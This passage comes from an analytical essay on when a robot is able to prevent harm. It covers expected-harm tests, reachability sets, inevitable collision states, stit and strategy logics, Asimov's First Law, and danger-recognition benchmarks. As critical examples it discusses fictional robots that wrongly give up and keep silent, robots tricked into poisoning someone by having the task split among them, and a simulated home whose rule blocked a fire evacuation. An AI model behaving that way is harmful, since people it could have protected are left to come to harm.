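3. Summon help from whoever could arrive in time, and tell them what the robot has been unable to do.
4. Avoid making things worse, for instance by blocking the stairs or announcing help that is not coming.
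5. Give aid afterwards, to the injured person and to anyone else who is hurt.
6. Report what happened, including what the robot believed it could and could not do.

The duties are ordered by how much of the original harm each can still prevent, and a robot that can carry out several at once should do so. The fourth duty falls outside this order because it applies throughout and limits how the robot may carry out the others. Each duty applies only when the robot is able to fulfil that particular duty. The playground worker whose whole body is paralysed cannot warn anyone, so he has no duty to do so while the paralysis lasts.

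The first three can change how likely or how severe the harm is, so a robot that can do any of them effectively still has influence, even if a full rescue is impossible. Asimov's seated robots overlooked this when they gave up on the man and kept quiet. A robot with no influence, like the one a kilometre from the roof, has only the last three duties. It should keep out of the ambulance's way, go to the man in case he has survived, and report what it saw. The report also lets someone else check whether the robot was as helpless as it thought.

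## How a robot can tell whether it is able to help

To apply an ability condition, a robot needs to predict whether it can influence a harm that has not yet occurred. It bases this prediction on its own state (its position, speed and battery charge), its available actions, a model of how the person and the hazard will behave, and the time left. For each action, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

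Let p(s | a) be the probability of harm of severity s if the robot takes action a. The expected harm is then

H(a) = Σ p(s | a) × s,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The robot passes the test if H(a) is lower than H(doing nothing) for at least one action. Strictly speaking, an action that makes matters worse is influence too, but a robot that can only make matters worse has no help to offer, so a duty to prevent harm can ignore it. The designer also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. For a robot that is already pushing a loaded trolley towards a ramp, it could mean letting go or carrying on.

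### A woman walking towards a stairwell

Suppose a woman looking at her phone will reach an open stairwell in 5 seconds and fall. (The figures here are invented.) A robot stands 9 metres from the point where it could intercept her. It moves at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.5 seconds to start, so it would arrive after 0.5 + 9/1.2 = 8 seconds, 3 seconds too late. But it can also shout a warning, which works 60 per cent of the time.

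If every fall is equally bad, only the probability of a fall matters. That probability is 1 if the robot does nothing or runs, and 0.4 if it shouts, so the robot can influence whether she falls even though it cannot guarantee her safety. If she is deaf, shouting changes nothing and the robot has no influence. Severity can also matter by itself. If a shout never prevented a fall but made people grab the handrail and fall less badly, the probability would stay at 1, but the shout would still be worth making.

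The result depends on when the robot runs the test. The table shows the probability of a fall for three possible times of the robot's first action, assuming the woman needs one second to hear a warning and stop.

| Robot's action | 9 seconds before the fall | 5 seconds before | Half a second before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run to intercept her | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shout | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
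| Shout, if she is deaf | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot loses its chance to intercept the woman 8 seconds before she falls, when she is still several steps from the edge. It can still warn her until one second before the fall. During that last second she is unhurt, but the robot can no longer prevent the fall.

### Reachable sets

Control engineers study which states a machine can reach within a given time, which is a closely related problem. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine's situation, such as its position, heading and speed. The states the machine can reach in that time are its reachable set. On an empty floor, the robot in the example can be anywhere within 1.2 × (5 − 0.5) = 5.4 metres of its starting point after 5 seconds. The interception point is 3.6 metres beyond that range.

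Engineers also work backwards from the goal. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, define the set of states from which a robot can reach a target by a deadline while avoiding danger on the way:

R(t) = {x | ∃u ∀d ∃τ ∈ [t, T]: ξ(τ) ∈ L and ξ(s) ∉ G for all s ∈ [t, τ]}.

Here x is the starting state, u is what the robot does, d is any disturbance, such as a slippery floor, and ξ(τ) is the resulting state at time τ. L is the target, G is the set of unsafe states and T is the deadline. In words, the robot has some way of acting that gets it to the target in time and keeps it out of danger until then, whatever the disturbance. In the stairwell example, L is the interception point, G includes the stairwell, and T is 5 seconds away. The robot would have to start within 4.5 metres instead of 5.4 if the floor might slow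 it to 1 metre per second.

The same method can identify states a machine should avoid. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a "backward reachable tube", the set of all starting states from which the worst disturbance will drive the machine into an unsafe state, whatever the machine does.

This computation takes too long for a robot with 5 seconds to spare. The standard method divides the possible states into a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray therefore train a neural network on solved examples, so that it can produce new sets in real time as the robot discovers obstacles. Because the network can be wrong, they draw random starting states from each set and simulate what happens. By their formula, if 688 random starts all succeed, one can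 be 99.9 per cent confident that the robot could reach the target from at least 99 per cent of the set. The robot's current state may still be one of the remaining states, from which it could not reach the target.

Standard reachability also assumes that the machine knows its own state exactly. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, point out that real robots act on noisy estimates, so a robot's safety system may step in too late. They add the robot's uncertainty to the state, so the region it must avoid grows when its estimate is poor. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability at each instant, but they do not establish it for a whole journey. The robot in the stairwell example is 3.6 metres too far away, so a half-metre error in its position would not matter. If it were 5.5 metres from the interception point, whether it judged itself able to help would depend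 on that error.

These methods test whether the robot can guarantee a safe outcome, which is more than the ability condition requires. If the woman's behaviour counts as part of the disturbance, the worst case is that she ignores the shout. No action then guarantees her safety, so the analysis classes her fall as unavoidable, even though shouting would cut the risk from 1 to 0.4. Finding that the robot can save her in the worst case is therefore strong evidence that it has influence, but finding that it cannot is very little help in deciding whether it should shout.

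### Crashes that become unavoidable early

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which a robot eventually hits something whatever path it follows. The definition takes into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. Fraichard and Asama conclude that a robot should never enter such a state.

LaValle's textbook page *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. Neither braking nor steering can now prevent a crash. The vehicle's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared (an assumed figure) and cannot steer round the wall, it needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 12 metres from 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, the crash therefore became unavoidable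 about 48 metres from the wall, or about 1.7 seconds away at that speed.

The delay can be much longer. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. It may fly on for some time, but if no manoeuvre can get it out, a crash became unavoidable when it entered the cave, or perhaps earlier, when it could no longer turn away.

A robot may be able to reduce the harm from a collision it cannot prevent. When the vehicle is 30 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid the crash, but full braking cuts the speed of impact from 100 km/h to about 61. This reduces the energy of the impact by more than 60 per cent, which could save the passengers' lives. A robot that judged itself powerless whenever a collision was inevitable would wrongly conclude that braking was pointless. The test based on expected harm avoids this mistake because it takes into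 account how severe the harm would be.

Inevitable collision states are also hard to identify. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is one. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, computed them from reachable sets and gave an example algorithm for stationary surroundings. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations either are overly conservative or fail to give a proper guarantee.

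A conservative approximation classifies too many states as hopeless. This error is safe when a robot is planning its own route, because it keeps the robot well away from trouble, but it is dangerous when the robot is deciding whether it has a duty to rescue someone, because the robot will skip rescues it could have carried out. An engineer who uses a collision-avoidance tool to test a robot's ability to help will have to reverse the direction of the tool's safety margin.

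The number of hopeless states also depends on what one assumes about everyone else. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) counts a state as an inevitable collision if, whatever the robot does, the obstacle could hit it by making some permitted movement. An obstacle that could chase the robot therefore adds states to the list, even if it never would. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues say the list becomes so long in crowds that robots spend too much time standing still. They replace the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision and allow for people reacting to the robot. A test of whether a robot can influence an outcome needs both changes, since a warning works only if the person who hears it reacts.

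A robot can also take away a person's chance to avoid a crash. Under a standard called passive safety, a robot must never be moving when a collision happens. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that this still allows the robot to stop where the other party has "no control choices left". If the robot in the stairwell example ran to the top of the stairs and stopped in front of someone hurrying down the corridor, it could satisfy passive safety and still cause a second fall. When the robot compares outcomes, it should therefore include how each action affects other people's ability to protect themselves.

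### Seeing to it that she is safe

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed logics for statements such as "the robot could have seen to it that she was safe". The philosopher Nuel Belnap and his collaborators created one called stit logic (short for "sees to it that"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains that stit logic represents time as a branching tree. Each moment has one past and many possible futures, and a complete path through the tree is called a history. An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into groups called choice cells. By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside one cell, but usually more than one history remains possible.

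There are two common definitions of seeing to it that something happens. On the first, called Chellas stit, the outcome must occur in every history in the chosen cell. The second, deliberative stit, adds that the outcome must fail to occur in at least one history through that moment, so that it was not already settled. Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, study omission, ability and obligation as well as action. If φ is the outcome, r is the robot, □φ means that φ is already settled and ◇φ means that φ is still possible, then

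[r dstit: φ] = [r cstit: φ] ∧ ¬□φ,

and "the robot can see to it that φ" becomes ◇[r dstit: φ]. At least one choice open to the robot guarantees φ, and φ was not going to happen anyway.

Five seconds before the fall, the robot can stand silent, run or shout. The woman falls in every history in which it stands silent or only runs. If it shouts, she stops in some histories and falls in others. None of the three choices guarantees her safety, so the robot cannot see to it that she is safe.

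The result for silence is more surprising, because under deliberative stit a robot that stays silent sees to it that she falls. She falls in every history in that choice cell and stops in some histories outside it, so both conditions hold. This is a harsh description of inaction, but it captures fairly well what it means to "allow a human being to come to harm". If she is deaf, she falls in every history, so her fall is already settled. Chellas stit would still class the robot as seeing to it that she falls, as it would for anything else that was bound to happen. Deliberative stit would not, so its extra condition serves as an ability condition.

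However, a slight uncertainty can overturn this result, because basic stit logic does not weigh histories by probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the woman will look up by herself and stop. The robot's silence no longer guarantees her fall, so the robot no longer sees to it that she falls, even though a shout would help her almost as much as before. The logic works well for defining what it means for a robot to allow harm that is sure to happen, but most harms are uncertain.

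"Could have" refers to an earlier moment. Nine seconds before the fall, the robot could have set off and arrived in time. It needed a strategy, meaning a plan for what to do at each moment until it reached her, because it could have set off and then stopped halfway. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman provide a logic for such strategies that treats events as a game between a system and its environment. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ means that a group C can keep φ true in all future states. The computer scientist Wojciech Jamroga explains that, in this kind of statement, the members of C can choose strategies that achieve the result "no matter what the agents outside C do". C may be one robot or several machines that could help only by acting together.

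In the stairwell example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G(she does not fall) is true nine seconds before the fall and false five seconds before it. Like the engineers' set R(t), the formula requires the robot to have a strategy that works whatever the environment does. A warning that works 60 per cent of the time therefore does not make the formula true, and R(t) has the same limitation.

Strategies in this logic are revocable, as Jamroga points out. A robot can wait beside the stairwell to make sure that it is always able to catch someone at the next time step. To catch someone, it has to stop waiting, so the logic lets it choose a new strategy for the part of the formula about what it can do next.

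An agent may also have a successful strategy without knowing which one it is. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a game with two face-down cards, an Ace that wins and a Joker that loses. The player knows that there is a winning strategy, which is to pick the Ace, but cannot tell which card is the Ace. The robot facing two unmarked gas valves is in the same position. Under standard alternating-time logic, it can stop the leak, but in practice it has influence without control. To express control, the logic would have to require a single strategy that works in every situation the robot cannot tell apart from the real one.

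### General abilities and opportunities

A robot that can stop a person from falling downstairs may not be able to do so from 9 metres away in 5 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. On one common view, a specific ability requires both the general ability and an opportunity to use it. A trained tennis player miles from any court has only the general ability to serve.

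The test of influence measures a robot's specific ability, while a laboratory trial measures its general ability, and the trial's results may not carry over to other places. The encyclopedia also describes "local" abilities, which an agent can use only in a narrow range of conditions. A robot that catches every test dummy on a dry, well-lit floor may have only a local ability. Buyers deciding which robot to put near a staircase need to know about general abilities, but an investigator asking whether a particular robot neglected its duty needs to know about its specific ability.

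A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a robot is able to help. A robot that turned the right gas valve by luck did not have what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls an "intentional" ability, which requires some control over the result. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably had the ability to make it. If a robot shouts a warning and someone walks on anyway, the warning was not necessarily useless, because a warning that works 60 per cent of the time still fails 40 per cent of the time.

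### Where the test goes wrong

The test compares only the actions on its list. If the list contains movements but no sounds, the robot will find that it has no influence over the woman's fall, which is correct for the actions it considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Mandelkern and colleagues with a definition of ability that has almost the same form as the test: an agent can do something if there is a "practically available" action by which it would succeed if it tried. The encyclopedia notes that the definition does not explain what makes an action available.

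In Keith Lehrer's example of a bowl of sweets, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. Similarly, a robot may have a loudspeaker that would work if its planning software used it, but shouting is not on the software's list of possible actions. Whether the robot "can" shout is then debatable, but the person who wrote the software could certainly have added shouting to the list.

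A rule can also forbid an action that the robot could otherwise take. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a simulated smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark. The house could switch on the lights and tell people to leave, but it followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. People needed light to get out, so saving them depended on a bad consequence, and the rule prohibited the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher say that the model looked straightforward and that many people might have missed the problem. A log from this house would have shown that no permissible action could help.

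Lists of single actions also leave out combinations. Suppose half of the people who ignore a warning still hesitate for 3 seconds to see who shouted. If the woman hesitated, she would reach the stairwell after 8 seconds, just as the robot arrived. Shouting and running together would therefore lower the risk from 0.4 to 0.2, although running alone would not lower it.

A robot that looks only one action ahead can lose its ability to help later. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) analysed a program that simulates each action open to a robot and keeps those with the least bad outcome for people. The design has also run on physical robots. In their model, a robot and two people move on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that person, the person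 never falls in. But the second person still had about a 72 per cent chance of falling in, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, close to its goal, leaving the hole between it and the second person. These falls do not contradict the proof, which applies only when the robot believes it has a safe path to the person in danger.

Wrongly assuming that the woman is deaf is worse than wrongly assuming that she can hear. The first error keeps the robot silent and loses her a 60 per cent chance of being saved, while the second only wastes a shout. If the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is deaf, it should estimate the risk after a shout at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, compared with 1 if it stays silent. How to act when the danger itself is uncertain is a larger problem, but a robot should not conclude that it is powerless from a guess about someone's hearing.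 Its model of the person also has to include harmful reactions, since someone who sees a heavy machine rushing at her may step backwards, towards the stairs.

Designers may also add a threshold so that the robot ignores small effects. The philosopher Romy Jaster defines ability partly in this way, requiring an agent to succeed in "a sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which it intends to act. This definition is reasonable for an ability such as playing the piano, but as a condition on a duty to rescue it would excuse the robot too often. If the threshold were a 70 per cent reduction in risk, the robot would have no duty to shout, although even a warning that worked only 5 per cent of the time would save one person in twenty from a fall and do no more harm than making a little noise.

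Robots need some threshold for acting, or they will behave like the ones at Hyper Base. Those robots caused trouble because they responded to tiny dangers, not because they were ineffective. The threshold should therefore apply to the size of the danger, or to the benefit of acting compared with its drawbacks, and not to the robot's chance of success alone.

The last difficulty is that a robot can have influence under this test even when using it would be unreasonable. Suppose the stairwell is in a hospital, and the robot can trigger an emergency shutdown that closes a fire door in front of the woman but also cuts the power to an operating theatre. If H(a) includes only harm to her, triggering the shutdown is the best action available. Counting harm to everyone corrects that mistake but leaves out damage to property and to the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their program always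 ranks people's outcomes above the robot's. It therefore rules out a robot moving "too close" to someone to avoid its own destruction, although that might be the sensible choice.

A robot should record an action it is able to take as possible, even if the consequences would be severe. People often say "I can't" when they mean that the consequences would be too severe, but if a robot did this, its records would present a decision as a measurement. The robot in the hospital was able to close the door, and whoever reviews the accident should be able to see that it had this option, what the consequences of the shutdown would have been, and who decided that they were too severe.

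## Dangers the robot cannot fully see

Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) takes place on Solaria, a planet where robots far outnumber people. Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, goes there to investigate a murder. While he is talking by hologram to the planet's head of security, the man collapses from poison in his drink. Baley is too far away to touch him and can only call on the man's robots for help. A roboticist named Jothan Leebig had tricked robots into poisoning the drink.

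Baley argues that the First Law, as people usually quote it, hides how a robot can harm someone unknowingly. In his version, which Clarke quotes, a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" would injure a person, and may not "knowingly" allow anyone to come to harm. He accuses the roboticists of defrauding mankind by leaving those words out. The missing words add a knowledge condition, which limits a duty to dangers the robot knows about or should know about. Baley's wording covers only the dangers it knows about.

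A murderer can exploit this by dividing the work. In Clarke's example, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve the milk. The first robot does not know that anyone will drink the milk, and the second does not know that anything has been added to it. The person who drinks the milk dies, although both robots have obeyed Baley's version of the Law and together had all the facts they needed to prevent the death.

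The trick fails if the second robot learns what the first did to the milk. The first robot could label the glass, or the second could ask over Solaria's planet-wide robot network. But the murderer can then divide the job into smaller steps, so that one robot fetches a bottle, another decants it and a third pours, until no robot's part looks odd enough to report. Robots could refuse every order whose purpose they do not know, but then they would be of little use, because most orders are parts of a larger task.

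A robot's ignorance can also lead to a death that nobody intended. Clarke points out that a robot with no training in first aid might move an accident victim and break the person's spinal cord. The robot would be trying to fulfil its duty to prevent harm, and the word "knowingly" would not keep it from moving the victim.

### What is best in fact and what is best on the evidence

The British philosopher Derek Parfit popularised a case he adapted from the American legal scholar Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is coming. As far as the rescuer can tell, they are equally likely to be in either shaft. The rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft completely. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other one drowns all ten. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the lowest miner.

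Blocking a shaft at random leads to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. Most people agree that the rescuer should block neither, yet the rescuer knows that this is not the best act, because blocking the miners' shaft would save everyone. The act that is best on the evidence differs here from the act that is best in fact because the evidence is incomplete, even though it is not misleading.

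Suppose an engineer gave a rescue robot the duty to take whichever act in fact leads to the least harm. Blocking neither shaft would certainly breach this duty, whereas blocking one at random would have a 50 per cent chance of fulfilling it. A robot built to comply as often as possible would therefore block one and risk all ten lives, and on average four more miners would die than if it blocked neither. A duty stated in terms of evidence avoids this flaw because it requires the robot to block neither shaft until it learns more.

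The action that is in fact best still matters, because it explains why learning more is worthwhile. If one of the miners telephones to say where they are, the rescuer can save all ten instead of nine. Investigators can also judge results by comparing them with what that action would have achieved, but this is a poor way to judge the robot, as Vranas's case of the dead railway button showed.

"Evidence" is also a better word than Baley's "knowingly". A robot that sees a 40 per cent chance of a fall does not know that anyone will fall, so Baley's wording would allow it to do nothing. The duty also should not depend on what the robot believes. If its camera shows a person stumbling towards an open stairwell and its software puts the risk at one in a thousand, the software is faulty, and trusting that estimate should not excuse the robot. Clarke observes that most of the probabilities in such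 decisions are matters of human or robot judgement. Someone therefore has to be able to compare the robot's estimates with what its sensors recorded.

Clarke describes an Asimov story in which a production accident has left a robot with a defective mind. When a man pretends to attack it, the robot brushes his arm aside and breaks it. Clarke says this did not breach the First Law, because the robot did not knowingly injure the man. That seems fair to the robot, but any competent machine would have had enough evidence to expect the injury. A test based on that evidence would at least show that this robot was unfit to work near people.

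### A safe with an unknown code

Suppose a child has swallowed poison and the antidote is in a safe with a four-digit code. The code is 4719 and the robot can press every key, so it is physically able to enter the right code. But it does not know the code, so in the ordinary sense of "can", it cannot open the safe.

Whether the robot passes the test of influence here depends on whose probabilities are used. Entering 4719 is certain to open the safe, but the robot doesn't know which of the 10,000 possible codes is correct, so from its position each has a one in 10,000 chance of working. An investigator who judged the robot by the facts rather than by what it knew would find that it had let the child die by pressing the wrong keys.

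The robot still has a little influence, but not control. If each attempt takes 3 seconds and the child has ten minutes, it can try 200 codes, which gives it a 2 per cent chance of success. With a six-digit code, the chance falls to 0.02 per cent. Unlike turning the wrong gas valve, entering a wrong code does no damage (assuming the safe doesn't lock itself after a few failures), so the robot may as well keep trying.

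The robot could get the code by telephoning the safe's owner. If the owner answers seven times in ten, the call is worth far more than ten minutes of guessing, and the robot can keep trying codes while it calls. A robot that lacks only a code may gain control by asking one question, whereas a robot too weak to lift a beam will usually still be too weak a minute later. The robot's list of possible actions should therefore include asking and looking as well as moving.

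### How sure the robot should be before it intervenes

A robot with incomplete evidence needs a rule for deciding when a suspicion justifies action. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the robot's evidence, and H the size of the harm if it happens. Let e be the effectiveness of an intervention, meaning the share of the expected harm that it prevents, and C its cost, which people bear whether or not the danger was real. If the robot does nothing, the expected harm is p × H. If it intervenes, the total is p × (1 − e) × H + C. Intervening is better when

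p × e × H > C,

or, in terms of probability, when p > C / (e × H).

Suppose a fall down the stairs has H = 100. A shouted warning works 60 per cent of the time and counts as 3 units of harm because it startles people. Grabbing the person works 90 per cent of the time but counts as 30 units of harm because a heavy machine may bruise someone or knock them over. The robot should warn when p is above 3/60 = 0.05 and should consider grabbing only when p is above 30/90 ≈ 0.33. When p is 0.05, 19 out of 20 warnings go to people who were never in danger.

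An intervention that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but another may be better still. The table shows the net benefit of three policies, assuming the robot is close enough to grab the person and can see whether a warning has worked.

| Probability of danger | Warn | Grab | Warn, then grab only if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.6 | −26.4 | −11.2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | −12 | 4.2 |
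| 0.5 | 27 | 15 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 54 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

If the robot has time only to warn or to grab, grabbing is better only when p is above 0.9, a much stricter requirement than 0.33. If it has time for both, grabbing without warning is never the best policy. These figures assume that someone who ignores a warning is as likely to be in danger as before. In practice, they may ignore it because they have seen the stairs, which is a reason for the robot to be slower to grab them.

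Asimov's robots illustrate both extremes of this rule. In his first robot story, as Clarke recounts, a tractor was about to hit a little girl when a robot called Robbie snatched her up without slowing down, which knocked the breath out of her. The danger was almost certain, and the harm Robbie did was trivial in comparison. The robots at Hyper Base behaved as though C were zero, so any p above zero was enough to send them after the technicians.

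Whether the rule is fair depends partly on who is harmed. It treats a sure harm of size 1 as equal to a 1 per cent chance of a harm of size 100, even if the two harms would fall on different people. Clarke notes that Asimov's stories raise this kind of trade-off but handle it inconsistently. A designer who agrees with *The Robots of Dawn* that active harm generally outweighs passive harm could count injuries by the robot more heavily. Doubling the harm assigned to a grab, for example, raises its threshold from 0.33 to 0.67. The rule does not settle how to weigh such harms, but whoever sets the figures has to write the choice down.

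### Looking uses up the time to act

Clarke asks whether a robot should protect a person at once, "by instinct", or pause to gather more data. If it pauses, the robot might find a better plan or learn that someone else is in greater danger. It might also wait until it is too late to help, which Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis".

The woman walking towards the stairwell will reach it in 5 seconds. Suppose she is wearing headphones today and needs 1.5 seconds to notice a warning and stop. A warning after 3.5 seconds would be too late to stop her, however certain the robot has become by then. The robot cannot see whether a barrier closes off the stairs, and it puts the probability of danger at 0.5.

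If the robot warns her at once, the net benefit is 0.5 × 60 − 3 = 27. If it spends 2 seconds checking for the barrier and then warns her only if the stairs are open, the net benefit is 0.5 × (60 − 3) = 28.5. If the check takes 4 seconds, the net benefit is zero. Checking first can therefore add only 1.5, by sparing her an unnecessary shout, and it risks losing the 27. It is better than warning her at once only if the robot is at least 95 per cent sure of finishing in time.

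The comparison changes if the robot is standing next to her and deciding whether to grab her. Grabbing her at once is worth 15, while checking first and grabbing her only if the stairs are open is worth 30, so checking first is better if it has more than an even chance of finishing in time. The robot has to trade off time between looking and acting only when it must finish one before starting the other. A sensible robot would therefore shout immediately and use the next few seconds to decide whether it needs to do anything rougher.

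### The objection that ignorance pays

The main objection to a knowledge condition is that it rewards robots and their manufacturers for not looking for dangers. If a duty covers only the dangers a robot is aware of, a robot with its camera switched off has almost no duties. A manufacturer could cut its costs and liabilities by leaving out sensors.

In an extreme case from *The Naked Sun*, Leebig is working on spaceships with robot brains that would not recognise that other ships usually carry people. A warship of this kind could destroy a crewed ship without breaking Baley's version of the First Law, because its designer had made sure it would never find out about the crew.

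The usual reply is to hold the robot responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew, which requires a duty to look. Without limits, that duty would be as boundless as the inaction clause, and a robot would have to search every building in town for people in trouble. A workable version would state where the robot must look, for which dangers and how often. A robot at the top of a staircase, for example, might have to check the corridor leading to the stairs for people about to fall, at intervals based on how long it takes to help.

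In the stairwell example, the woman is visible for 5 seconds and the warning has to begin within the first 3.5. If the robot needs half a second to analyse an image, it must take one within the first 3 seconds, so it has to look at least once every 3 seconds. A robot that looked once every 10 seconds would notice only about three in ten such people in time. The robot must keep to this schedule whether or not it suspects a danger, so it can have a duty to find out about dangers it doesn't yet know exist. Missing a check is a breach even if the corridor was empty, so an inspector can find the fault before anyone falls.

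The duty has to cover faults in the robot's sensors too. Clarke recounts an Asimov story about a computer that supposedly won a war. Enemy action had damaged its receptors, leaving it with scarce and poor data, and the managers responsible concealed this even from one another. A robot with a dirty lens should report that it cannot see the stairs, because if it reports that they are clear, everyone who relies on it is worse off than if it had no camera.

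A robot that watches for danger intrudes on people's privacy, and the intrusion is greatest where watching would help most. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites US National Safety Council figures that put preventable deaths in 2023 at nearly a quarter of a million. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A robot that looked for all of these would have to watch people in the bath. People may reasonably prefer some risk of drowning to that, or accept a cruder sensor that can detect whether someone is lying still but cannot show their face. The remedy for task-splitting also reduces privacy, because robots that share records to catch a poisoner also share what everyone else has asked them to do.

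False alarms are the other problem. Suppose one approach to the stairs in 10,000 is dangerous, and the robot's software detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raises an alarm at 1 per cent of the safe ones. Over 10,000 approaches, it will raise about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is therefore only about 0.009, well below the 0.05 that justifies a shout, so the robot should respond to an alarm by looking again. An alarm would justify shouting straight away only if the software raised false alarms at fewer than 0.17 per cent of safe approaches.

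A robot that warns people too readily also makes its later warnings less effective, because people learn to ignore them. If the effectiveness of a warning falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold for giving one rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the robot then has to stay silent about some dangers it could once have helped prevent.

### How well machines recognise a developing injury

A duty to look for danger achieves little if the robot cannot recognise it. Jindal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built a set of tests called ASIMOV-2.0 to measure this ability. They produced 319 written scenarios from reports of injuries in 2023 collected by about 100 US hospitals, and used an AI video generator to make 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Of these clips, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 show potentially confusing scenes without one. Five people judged each clip.

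GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent on the written scenarios when picking the most likely injury from four choices. They did worse at judging what an action would do. The best score was 74 per cent for predicting whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, or leave it unchanged, and 66 per cent for predicting how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. These predictions are closer to what a rescuer needs, since they amount to estimating e and what remains of H.

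Accuracy also fell when the models watched a danger on video instead of reading about it. The gap was 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 per cent for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The writer of a text scenario has already picked out the details that matter, such as the pill in a toddler's mouth, but a robot in a kitchen has to notice them itself.

In the most relevant test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury in each clip. Its answers differed from the human judges' by 0.75 seconds on average, and in 56 per cent of the clips they were within half a second. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but even an estimate that is half a second late can be too late to prevent an injury. If the woman needs 1.5 seconds to stop and the robot estimates its last chance 0.75 seconds too late, it will shout when she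 can no longer stop in time. A robot should therefore act before its estimated last moment, early enough to allow for its usual error, even though this will cause some extra false alarms.

Real conditions are probably harder than the test. The test question concerns an injury that the clip has already shown, whereas a robot has to identify its last chance to prevent an injury before it happens. Jindal and colleagues also kept only clips on which the judges' timings agreed closely, with a standard deviation below one second, so the ambiguous cases are missing. About a third of the clips contain an injury, while almost no real walk down a corridor does, so the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a household would get. However, the models date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

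The need to respond quickly makes the problem worse. Robots often need small models that run on their own hardware, which respond faster and can keep video of the home from leaving it. But Jindal and colleagues found that smaller models generally scored lower. GPT-5-mini, for example, was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. In another part of the benchmark, models had to point to objects in 164 images while respecting a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest load it can lift. They broke those limits between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. Small models improved when they had more computation for reasoning before they answered, but a robot beside a stairwell may not have time for that.

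*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest robot-reasoning model finds the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when a robot should stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These results do not show whether the model times a rescue better or worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the events are different, and it is easier to anticipate when a cup will be full than when a person will trip.

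Hansen and Xu also report that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Halting, even if it worked perfectly, would protect people only from the robot and would not help the woman at the top of the stairs.

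ASIMOV-Agentic, a successor to ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to testing a knowledge condition. It measures whether a model will refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person to step in when it is uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic but gives no scores. Asking for help is the right response to the locked safe if the model asks early enough for someone to answer.

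These tests mostly measure a model's statements about a scene, which may differ from what a robot does in it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) describes a method for studying vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. The method uses videos in which a robot causes a household accident, such as dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. It compares the model's internal activity in calm frames with its activity just before and just after the harm becomes visible. A second analysis checks whether the model's first predicted movement is towards the danger or away from it.

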